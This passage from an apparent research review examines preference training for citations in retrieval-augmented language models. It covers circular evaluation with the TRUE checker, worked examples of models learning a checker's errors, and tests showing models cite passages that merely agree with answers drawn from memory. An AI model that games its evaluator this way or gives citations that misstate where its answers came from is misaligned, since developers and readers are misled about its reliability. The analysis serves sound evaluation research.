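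He then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the models to use only the material and to point out any part it did not cover. Unsupported claims about uncovered parts fell to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the covered parts, while Claude did not. These results are much better than those of the prompted models in the Trust-Align tests, but the task was easier because the reference material was short and clean. Mohammadi also calls the study a pilot. Preference training has to beat such a prompt to be worthwhile, and for newer models the prompt may be a stronger baseline than the older results suggest.

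The remaining errors were subtler. For example, when asked whether job sites allowed bots, a model answered "No", although the material said only that many prohibit them. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 2% of Claude's covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added or exaggerated claim, compared with 17% and 19% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Mohammadi also tested RAGAS, a common automatic measure of faithfulness, on 20 responses. It gave none of them full marks, not even the five he judged free of unsupported claims, partly because it counted statements like "I don't have that information" as unsupported. If developers used such a measure to label preference pairs, the labels could favour a confident answer over an honest statement that the documents lack the necessary information.

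A prompt is also less effective when a document is misleading instead of incomplete. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested small models on questions with five passages. In one condition, a plausible wrong answer replaced the correct one in a passage, and only a refusal counted as correct. An instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but failed when it was misleading. Trust-Align's labels would also call for a refusal here, as they do when the search returns only the outdated passage B, although the documents alone give the model no reason to refuse.

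## What do higher scores show when the same checker labels the training pairs?

Song and colleagues used the attribution checker TRUE to label Trust-Align's training data, to decide which test questions the documents could answer, and to score the trained model's citations. If TRUE regularly accepts some kind of unsupported sentence, the training pairs favor such sentences, and the model's score rises when it writes more of them. Scoring a model with the checker that labelled its training pairs, or with a closely related one, is circular evaluation.

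### How much the labeller and the scorer overlap

*PA-RAG* (Wu and colleagues) used the same checker, TRUE, to correct the preferred citations and to score the finished model. *A3* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) probably also used TRUE for both training and evaluation. It kept a training example only if TRUE gave its citations an F1 of at least 0.9, and then reported citation scores on ALCE. The paper does not name the model that computed those scores, but ALCE's standard checker is TRUE.

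Switching to a second checker helps less if both were trained on the same public datasets of sentence pairs, because they may make errors on the same sentences. Even when their training differs, if both check only whether a passage supports a sentence, a model that learns to write safe, trivial sentences will score well with each. An independent checker needs different training and preferably a different way of judging. Human raters have the least in common with an automatic labeller, though they also make mistakes.

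| Method | What labelled the pairs | What scored the trained model | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (PA-RAG) | TRUE for citations; lists of expected answers for completeness | TRUE for citations; the same kind of list for correctness | Same checker |
| Song and colleagues (Trust-Align) | Reference claims and TRUE; citation recall and precision help rank the rejected answers | TRUE, through the same recall and precision | Same checker and same measures |
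| Wang and colleagues (A3) | TRUE filters the preferred answers; fixed rules and a language model make the rejected ones | ALCE's citation measures | Probably the same checker |
| Li and colleagues (APO) | The prompt behind each statement, after a Self-RAG critic has screened the originals | TRUE | Different checkers, similar definition of support |
| Bi and colleagues (Context-DPO) | Templates filled with planted or real facts | Text matching against the planted answer | No checker, but the same definition of success |
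| Chuang and colleagues (SelfCite) | The model's own probabilities | GPT-4o | Independent judge |

Replacing the checker with a language model does not always make the judge independent. Wu and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 compare answers from before and after preference training, and it chose the later answer in 65% to 75% of cases. But an earlier version of GPT-3.5 had written the preferred answers for two of the three training stages, so the judge may have favored a style like its own. The judge's instructions asked about correctness and the use of documents but did not mention citations.

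GPT-4o did not label SelfCite's preference pairs. On the same benchmark, it also showed no obvious bias toward its own answers, giving them an average citation F1 of 65.6, compared with 67.2 for Claude 3 Sonnet's.

Developers can also adapt a system to a measure without using its checker. At test time, APO's software gives any uncited statement the citations of the next cited one. ALCE gives an uncited statement a recall of 0, so copying citations can raise recall but cannot lower it, although wrong citations do lower precision.

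### What the checker's mistakes do to the score

Suppose a model writes 100 citations, and 60 of them support their statements. The checker accepts 90% of those 60 and 20% of the other 40, or 54 + 8 = 62 citations. The measured score of 62% is close to the true 60% because the 8 bad citations the checker accepts nearly cancel the 6 good ones it rejects.

Now suppose the developers keep only the 62 accepted citations, and the model learns to write citations just like them. The same checker accepts all the new citations, so the score is 100%. True support is 54 out of 62, or 87%. Training raised true support by 27 points, but it raised the score by 38.

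Preference pairs also use the 38 rejected citations, of which 32 are unsupported and 6 are supported. If the developers match accepted and rejected citations at random, the pairs divide like this:

| Preferred citation | Rejected citation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Unsupported | 73% |
| Supported | Supported | 14% |
| Unsupported | Unsupported | 11% |
| Unsupported | Supported | 2% |

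The checker rarely prefers the worse citation. But in a quarter of all pairs, the two citations are equally good or equally bad, and the only consistent difference is that the checker accepts one and rejects the other. Training on these pairs teaches the model what the checker accepts and nothing about whether a source supports a claim. SFT on the accepted citations includes the 8 bad ones but not this contrast between accepted and rejected citations.

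The gap grows if the checker's mistakes are easier to produce than good citations. In the moons example, passage A reports 128 new moons and a total of 274. The sentence "Saturn gained 274 moons in March 2025 (A)" is false, but it takes its planet, figure and date from the passage, and a checker that relies heavily on shared words may accept it. Suppose that each further round of training doubles the number of such citations relative to the supported ones:

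| | Supported | Unsupported but accepted | Score | True support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After filtering | 54 | 8 | 100% | 87% |
| One round later | 54 | 16 | 100% | 77% |
| Two rounds later | 54 | 32 | 100% | 63% |

By the end, the model is almost back where it started, and the score has not changed. This can happen only if the checker's mistakes follow a pattern, because a model cannot learn to trigger errors that occur at random.

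An independent judge can understate the gain. If a second checker has the same error rates as the first but makes unrelated mistakes, it will accept about 50 of the 62 filtered citations. That gives a score of 81% and a gain of 19 points, instead of the true 27. Studies with a separate judge may therefore report smaller leads for preference training partly because of that judge's errors.

Developers who know a checker's error rates can correct for them:

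true support = (score − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

For the independent checker, this gives (0.81 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 87%, which is correct. For the circular score of 100%, it gives 114%, which is impossible. The error rates measured before training no longer apply to the trained model, because the checker now accepts every unsupported citation the model writes.

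Wu and colleagues justify their use of TRUE by citing its human evaluation in ALCE. Gao and colleagues carried out that evaluation in 2023, before any of these methods existed, so it cannot show how accurate TRUE is on outputs from models trained on its labels.

### How often checkers are wrong

In that evaluation, TRUE agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of citation recall judgements. The invented checker is about as accurate, with 54 + 32 = 86 correct judgements out of 100. But checkers with the same agreement rate can distort training by different amounts. A checker that accepts all 60 supported citations and 14 unsupported ones also makes 86 correct judgements, and 81% of the citations left after filtering with it are supported. A checker that accepts 46 supported citations and no unsupported ones makes 86 correct judgements too, but 100% of the citations left are supported. Developers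 therefore need to know the rate of false acceptances separately.

The human check in A3 gives a hint of that rate. Three undergraduates rated 100 random examples from the dataset and judged the evidence sufficient for 78%. Wang and colleagues do not say outright that these examples had passed the filter. If they had, the raters found the evidence lacking in about a fifth of examples whose citations TRUE had rated as nearly perfect. The two tests differ, since TRUE works sentence by sentence and the raters judged whole answers. The raters also sometimes disagreed with one another, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

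False rejections are harder to notice, because the rejected examples disappear from the data. TRUE kept 42% of the 31,823 examples that Wang and colleagues generated from Wikipedia, but only 6% of the 19,924 they generated from scientific papers. A different language model wrote the scientific examples, and its citations may have been worse. TRUE may also have failed to recognize support in technical prose, in which case it removed good examples and kept mostly simple ones. Having people review some rejected examples could have distinguished between these explanations.

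Li and colleagues reviewed rejected answers, but for another purpose. They took 50 of APO's answers to ASQA questions in which TRUE had found errors, and classified the errors by hand:

| Error | Share |
|---|---|
| Fabricated statement | 48.4% |
| Wrong or missing attribution | 26.4% |
| Omission | 18.7% |
| Mistaken synthesis of several sources | 6.5% |

The shares are consistent with a total of 91 errors, or nearly two per answer. The review also found that some errors arose because retrieved documents were cut off and the model tried to complete them. But TRUE had already flagged all 50 answers, so the review could not find any false acceptances. It also doesn't give a rate of false rejections, because the table has no category for cases in which TRUE was wrong.

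The low share of mistaken syntheses may also be misleading. These errors recombine real facts from the cited sources, so an automatic checker may miss them more often than plain fabrications. If TRUE misses many of them, they will be rare among the answers it rejects, even if they are common overall. That could also explain why removing the synthesis pairs from APO's training data had no effect on citation F1, which is computed with TRUE.

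Partial support is another weak point because GPT-4o, as SelfCite's judge, gives credit for it and TRUE does not. The two can therefore score the same citation differently without either being clearly wrong.

One of PA-RAG's published examples, a question asking for the name of the process in which an egg and a sperm fuse, shows how fine the distinctions can be. A retrieved passage explains that the sperm's nucleus and centrioles enter the egg, "but not the mitochondria". Before preference training, the model cited this passage for the claim that the nucleus, mitochondria and centriole all enter. The passage mentions all three, and only the word "not" makes the claim false. After training, the model wrote that the nucleus, centriole "and other cellular structures" enter the egg. This is better but still only partly supported, since the passage doesn't mention any other structures that enter.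 Wu and colleagues don't report TRUE's output for either sentence.

Statements that need several sources are also harder to check, because the checker has to combine the passages before it can judge. They are uncommon, so a weakness on them would barely affect an average score. In the data for PA-RAG's first training stage, after TRUE had corrected the citations, about 71% of claims cited one document and 5% to 7% cited three or more.

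More recent language models can also disagree as judges. When two Claude models judged the same replies in Mohammadi's pilot, the stronger one found added or exaggerated claims far more often. A developer's choice between those two judges would matter more than many of the published differences between training methods.

### Signs of inflation in the published results

Circularity is most likely to affect comparisons between a model trained on a checker's choices and one that was not. Wang and colleagues report that their Mistral-7B model scored 84.4 for citation recall and 87.0 for citation precision on ASQA, compared with 73.0 and 76.5 for GPT-4. The Mistral model had been trained on examples that passed the TRUE checker, and GPT-4 had not. GPT-4 scored higher, 41.3 to 31.7, on the share of expected short answers included in its responses, which is measured without a citation checker.

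Citation and correctness scores diverged more sharply on ELI5. After preference training, the same Mistral model's citation recall rose from 37.6 to 60.7 and its citation precision from 36.9 to 68.9, while its coverage of the expected claims fell from 8.6% to 6.0%. Some of the citation gain may come from the model writing fewer or safer claims.

Other results from A3 suggest that the training improved more than the checker's scores. On PopQA, where the score depends on the answer, not its citations, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 14.2 points after preference training, depending on the base model.

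Wang and colleagues also tried a different checker as the filter. They replaced TRUE with ModernBERT-base-nli, a smaller model for the same task, and compared the models after supervised fine-tuning on ASQA:

| Source of the irrelevant documents added to the input | Filtered by TRUE (recall / precision) | Filtered by ModernBERT (recall / precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Other scientific categories | 81.7 / 80.0 | 80.5 / 80.2 |
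| Same category | 81.5 / 80.6 | 81.0 / 80.9 |
| Same sub-category | 77.2 / 76.5 | 78.4 / 77.6 |

If fitting TRUE's particular errors were a large part of the gain, the TRUE-filtered models should lead clearly, and they don't. However, the two filters kept nearly the same number of examples (14,500 and 14,790), so Wang and colleagues may have swapped the filter only for the scientific papers, which supplied about a tenth of the data. The experiment also covers only SFT, and preference training is likely to fit a checker more closely.

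In Trust-Align, DPO improved LLaMA-3-8B's choice of which questions to refuse on ASQA when judged by TRUE's labels, but not when judged by word matching alone. The result therefore depends on the labeller, though this does not prove that TRUE's version is wrong, because word matching is the cruder method.

### Whether a gain on one measure carries over to others

If training on one measure improves the ability it is meant to measure, scores on other measures of that ability should rise too. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chains of thought, the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to the answer. The team sampled several chains for each multiple-choice question, scored them with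 one automatic measure of faithfulness, and used the best and worst as the preferred and rejected responses. They then tested the trained model on that measure and on other measures of faithfulness. The study does not involve citations, but its set-up is close to that of citation training.

Four of the measures alter the reasoning and record how far the probability of the original answer falls. Early Answering cuts the reasoning short, Adding Mistake inserts an error, and Filler Token replaces the text with meaningless symbols. For these three, a larger fall means the reasoning is counted as more faithful. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning, so the probability should not fall and the ideal score is 0. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, after DPO on each measure.

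| Trained on | Early Answering | Adding Mistake | Filler Token | Paraphrasing (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early Answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler Token | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on Adding Mistake nearly doubled its own score. It slightly lowered Early Answering, raised Filler Token by 0.008 and moved Paraphrasing further from its ideal. Someone who saw only the Adding Mistake score would conclude that the model's reasoning had become much more faithful. Training on Filler Token improved all four scores.

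Across three models, two datasets and both SFT and DPO, training on one of these four measures improved another in 96 of 144 cases. If the measures were unrelated, chance alone would produce about 72 improvements. Training on Adding Mistake made Paraphrasing worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two may conflict, because Paraphrasing rewards a model for keeping its answer and Adding Mistake rewards it for changing its answer.

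Training on a different kind of measure generalized better. This measure removes the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Training on it improved text-based measures in 47 of 55 cases.

This is only indirect evidence about citations. Automatic citation checkers all test for roughly the same thing, so gains probably carry over between them more often than between measures of reasoning. People can also judge whether a passage supports a sentence, whereas Sun and colleagues point out that no such standard exists for faithful reasoning. Still, their results show that preference training can raise the score it targets without raising closely related ones, and that DPO changes these scores more than SFT does, by an average of 0.020 compared with 0.013.

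Several rising scores are also not always independent evidence of improvement. When Sun and colleagues merged the weights of the models trained on Early Answering and Filler Token, the scores for Early Answering, Adding Mistake and Filler Token all rose well above those of either model, to between 0.23 and 0.38. Paraphrasing moved from −0.022 to −0.040. The three measures that rose all reward sensitivity to damaged reasoning, so they share a blind spot.

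### The case for a shared checker, and cheap ways to test it

Developers have good reasons to use TRUE both to label training pairs and to score the results. It takes little compute to run on tens of thousands of answers, and it scores the same answer the same way each time. Its wide use also makes results comparable. Li and colleagues took most of their baseline scores from earlier papers, which would have been impossible with a new scorer. Training with a flawed checker can still help, as in the invented example, where it raised true support from 60% to 87%. The test questions also differ from the training questions, so a higher score cannot come from memorized answers. PA-RAG's citation gains carried over to TriviaQA, which supplied none of its training data, though this doesn't show that they would hold under a different checker.

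When the same checker labels the training pairs and scores the results, a higher score is reasonable evidence that the training did what its designers intended, but weak evidence of how much better the citations are for a reader. Ranking similar methods that all trained on TRUE's labels is safer than comparing them with an outside model such as GPT-4, because each method has had a similar chance to learn TRUE's errors.

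The simplest remedy is to score the same answers again with a different kind of checker. This takes little extra work because the answers already exist, and a lead that shrinks sharply under the second checker is a warning sign. Developers can also use an independent score to decide when to stop training. When Chuang and colleagues trained SelfCite on too many examples, its citations grew longer and the scores GPT-4o gave them fell. SelfCite's own labelling score does not penalize extra citations, so it might well not have shown this decline.

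Developers can also require two checkers to agree before they label a pair. If a second checker in the invented example also has to accept each citation, the number of accepted citations falls from 62 to about 50, and the share that are truly supported rises from 87% to 97%. These figures assume that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, and the benefit shrinks as they share more training data.

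Neither remedy removes the need to read some accepted citations. In the invented example, where 62% of citations passed, a reviewer who checked 50 of those that passed would expect to find about six unsupported ones. That is enough to show a problem, though the estimated share of unsupported citations could be from about 4% to 22%. With 400 citations, the range narrows to about 10% to 16%. A review of this size would cost little compared with the human ratings behind GopherCite. To detect whether a model has learned the checker's mistakes, reviewers would need to read one sample from before preference training and one from after, without knowing which is which.

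## Do better citations mean that the model used its sources?

Suppose a model learned in training that Saturn has the most moons. Given the three passages, it writes "Saturn has the most moons" from memory, then adds "(A)" because passage A supports the sentence. This is called post-rationalization. The sentence is true, grounded and correctly cited, and a model that got the fact from passage A could have written the same text. An attribution checker reads only the passage and the sentence, so it accepts both answers. If its verdicts label the preference pairs, both answers become preferred responses, and the DPO loss rewards them equally because it depends only on the text.

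Post-rationalization sometimes produces a visibly wrong citation. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that can name the capital of Germany without retrieval but cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". When the cited passage does support the statement, post-rationalization can't be detected from the answer alone, so researchers have to change the documents and see how the model responds.

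### Three ways to test for use

| Test | Change to the input | Result that suggests the model used passage A |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Delete passage A | "Saturn" becomes much less probable |
| Substitution | Change 274 to 251 in passage A | The answer gives 251 |
| Planting | Copy "Saturn has the most moons" into passage C | The citation stays with A |

The removal and substitution tests can disagree about the same answer. A model that knows the figure 274 may write it without any passages but write 251 when passage A gives that figure. The removal test would then show that the model did not need the passage, while the substitution test would show that it followed the passage. When the model's memory and the passage are each enough to produce the answer, the answer has no single source. This is common. In *Cited but Unused*, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value in 220 of its claims without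 any passages, but for 191 of them it repeated a false value when the passages contained one.

### Planted words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They had it answer questions from Natural Questions, copied short cited phrases from its answers into other documents, and asked the questions again. Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

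In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control with nothing planted. In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article about him. When they added four words from its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the article was still in its input.

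Their control casts doubt on the 55% figure. A model will often cite a document again if it already cites it for another statement, with or without the planted words. In their version, the model cited such documents in 79% to 90% of cases with the planted words and in 100% without them. When they counted only citations attached to the claim in question, the rate with the planted words was 11% to 20%.

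The control is zero for relevant documents that the model had not cited. In those documents, the planted words attracted the citation for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions, 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which are all based on Wikipedia, but only 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses web text.

The planting test shows that some citations follow matching words. It does not show that the answer came from memory, because a model could read the Ledger article, answer from it and then cite the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the altered passage contains the claim's words, so citing it might count as following the instruction to use the passages. They did not check a sample by hand to see how often that interpretation fits.

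### Changed values

*Cited but Unused* tests where an answer came from by changing a value in the passages. The procedure finds a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages, replaces it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and asks the question again. It labels the claim as coming from the context if the model gives the false value, and from parametric knowledge if the model repeats the original. It leaves out questions that contain the original value and discards answers that give neither value. Answers that give both are also undecided, unless the model reports the false value while objecting to it.

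Qwen2.5-7B dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 although the altered passages gave 1952, so the claim came from memory. But it dated the first iPhone to 1967, as the altered passages did.

The main test used 800 ASQA questions with five passages each:

| Model | Claims with a clear result | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 456 | 8.3% |
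| Qwen2.5-7B | 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 446 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, though Llama-3.1-8B did so more often than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 4.5% on ELI5 and 2.4% on QAMPARI, but these figures are based on only four and three cases from memory, respectively.

The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. The main test moved dates by 18 to 40 years. The rates fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B with changes of 2 to 5 years, and rose to 16.3% and 17.6% with changes of 120 to 200 years. Some of these "memory" answers are therefore sensible rejections of an implausible date. An early version of the procedure left the original dates in passage titles, where models could still read them. Fixing this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

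In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the passage's date, added the date from its memory and warned that the source looked wrong. This is close to the most useful answer for a reader when the two dates conflict, but the procedure counts it as coming from the context. Without these cases, the model's memory rate would be 20.0%.

The rates probably understate how often models post-rationalize in normal use, because the test detects only memories strong enough to override a contradictory passage. When the passage is accurate, a model may answer from a weaker memory and cite the passage that agrees with it.

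### Why the finished answer reveals so little

The paper also tested whether detectors could find claims made from memory without altering the passages. It scored each detector by the chance that the detector ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the context, so guessing scores 0.5.

One group of detectors measured the model's confidence in the value with the passages in its input. For the five models with more than six memory cases, these detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.58. The same measure scored between 0.67 and 0.81 when taken without the passages. Once a passage states that a film came out in 1977, the model is confident of 1977 whether the date came from its memory or from the passage, so only its confidence without the passage distinguishes the two cases.

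But that confidence shows what a model has memorized, not what it used. Among the claims whose values Qwen2.5-7B had already memorized, the best detector scored only 0.65. For every detector and model, at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory, so most warnings would have been false alarms.

Attribution checkers scored about 0.5, no better than guessing. *Cited but Unused* argues that this happens because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary retrieval, but it does not explain this result, because the checkers read altered passages that no longer contained the remembered value. An accurate checker should have rejected the claims from memory. Instead, with Qwen2.5-7B, the main checker gave them a higher average support score (0.33) than claims from the context (0.21), although nearly all the passages cited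 for the context claims contained the value. The experiment therefore shows mainly that this checker was poor at noticing a changed date. The experiment did not include the TRUE checker.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a sentence that answers it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a similar sentence about something else. At the end of the answer, they measured whether the model preferred to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, component by component, to find which ones changed that preference.

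The citation depended heavily on whether the document and the question named the same entity. The question was identical in both runs, but changing the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question was enough to create or remove the citation. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations, with a negligible effect on whether the answers were correct.

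Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may produce citations by a shortcut that runs alongside the process that produces the answer. This is an inference, because they did not trace how the model produces the answer. The test documents may also have encouraged the shortcut, since matching names was enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. The result is weaker evidence about passages that name the right entity but don't contain the answer, which are common in real retrieval.

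### What preference training might change

If citing and answering are partly separate, preference training could improve one without affecting the other. PA-RAG's citation stage and SelfCite both left correctness almost unchanged, as would be expected if they changed only how models choose citations. In that case, a higher citation F1 would mean that the model had become better at finding passages that agree with its answers, whether or not the answers came from those passages.

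No published study appears to have tested whether DPO on citation pairs makes models rely more on the sources they cite. Context-DPO comes close, because its models repeated planted facts far more often after training, which they could do only by using the passages. But its answers had no citations, and it tested only cases where the passage contradicted the model's memory.

Khan and Bhuyan compared their base model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded correct answers, and for one agent also steps in its search, but never citations. Planted words attracted the agents' citations about as often as the base model's, with differences between −1.6 and +4.3 points across four datasets. The only statistically significant change was an increase of 3.0 points for the agent R-Search on RAGTruth. The study would probably have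 detected a change of 7 points or more. It shows that better answers need not bring more faithful citations, but it did not test training that rewards the citations themselves.

Rewarding a text-based measure of faithfulness would not establish that a model used its sources either. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, rewarded search agents for reasoning that reflected the documents they had retrieved, which raised the agents' score for such reasoning by about 14%. A language model judged the reasoning from the text, so reasoning that merely agreed with a document could still pass.

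### Pairs that could teach real use

The table shows what a model could learn from different preference pairs for the moons question. The last row is a preference-pair version of a penalty that Khan and Bhuyan propose for reinforcement learning.

| How developers build the pair | Preferred | Rejected | What the pair rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checker finds that A supports the statement | "Saturn has the most moons (A)" | "Saturn has the most moons (C)" | Citing a passage that agrees |
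| Removing A makes the statement less probable | "Saturn has the most moons (A)" | "Saturn has the most moons (C)" | Citing a passage that influenced the statement |
| They change 274 to 251 in passage A | "Saturn has 251 moons (A)" | "Saturn has 274 moons (A)" | Taking the figure from the passage |
| They write a passage about an invented planetary system | The planet named in the passage | Another planet | Reading the passage when memory cannot help |
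| They add the model's words to passage C | "Saturn has the most moons (A)" | "Saturn has the most moons (C)" | Ignoring matching words |

The first two rows have the same answers, so the labelling method makes no difference on an easy example. The method matters when several passages support a statement but only one influenced it. SelfCite's ranking uses both removal and a test of whether the cited text is enough by itself. But every preference pair keeps the original statement, so the training can at most teach a model to cite the sources it used, not to rely on them more.

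SelfCite's evaluation does not show whether the training achieved even that, because GPT-4o judged whether citations supported the statements, not whether they influenced them. Support and influence are related, since citation F1 on HotpotQA rose from 64.1 to 66.6 when Chuang and colleagues picked citations only by the effect of removing them. But removal is a weak test of whether a claim came from memory, scoring between 0.52 and 0.69 in *Cited but Unused*. Detecting claims from memory is a different task from ranking citations for one statement, so the low scores do not rule out SelfCite's approach.

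Changing values in a passage trains a model more directly to rely on it, but also rewards the model for repeating falsehoods. Invented subjects avoid this problem because they have no true answer for the model to abandon. However, the model might learn to read carefully only when a subject is unfamiliar, and keep answering familiar questions from memory. To detect this, developers would need factual and fictitious versions of the same task. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks often changed the questions or the evidence as well, so a performance gap between the two versions could have other causes.

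Ordinary training data may even make a model use the context less. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports, summarizing earlier work, that fine-tuning on many answers a model already knows strengthens its reliance on memory. This could easily happen with citation pairs, many of which use well-known facts from Wikipedia, although the evidence does not come from DPO on citations.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should cite itself or omit the citation when it has answered from memory. A preference pair could reward this by preferring "Saturn has the most moons" with no citation. ALCE would give that sentence a citation recall of 0, so the standard score penalizes a model for being honest about answering from memory.

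### When a supporting passage is enough

*Who Are All The Stochastic Parrots Imitating?* (2023) argues that citations need to back up an answer, not describe the model's reasoning. A reader who wants to check that Saturn has the most moons can find the statement in passage A, however the model arrived at it. People also state facts from memory and look up a reference afterwards, and the reference is still useful.

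For this purpose, a checker's labels are the right training target, but training on them works only if the cited passage fairly represents the evidence. A model with an outdated memory may answer "Jupiter" and cite passage B, which supports that answer, while ignoring passage A.

Other purposes require evidence that the model used its sources. If a company changes its refund period from 30 to 14 days, it expects its assistant's answers to change. An assistant that learned the old period in fine-tuning may keep saying 30 days while citing the new policy. Models in the substitution tests did the same, citing altered passages for values they had remembered. Tests run before the policy changed would not have revealed the problem, because the assistant's memory and the document still agreed.

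An engineer tracing a wrong answer also needs to know whether it came from a document or from training, to decide whether to correct the document or retrain the model. An organization that must show that a decision rested only on approved records needs to know this too, since a matching record does not rule out influence from training data. A developer who tests a system on famous subjects but deploys it on private files needs to know how much of its score came from memory, because memory will not help with the files.
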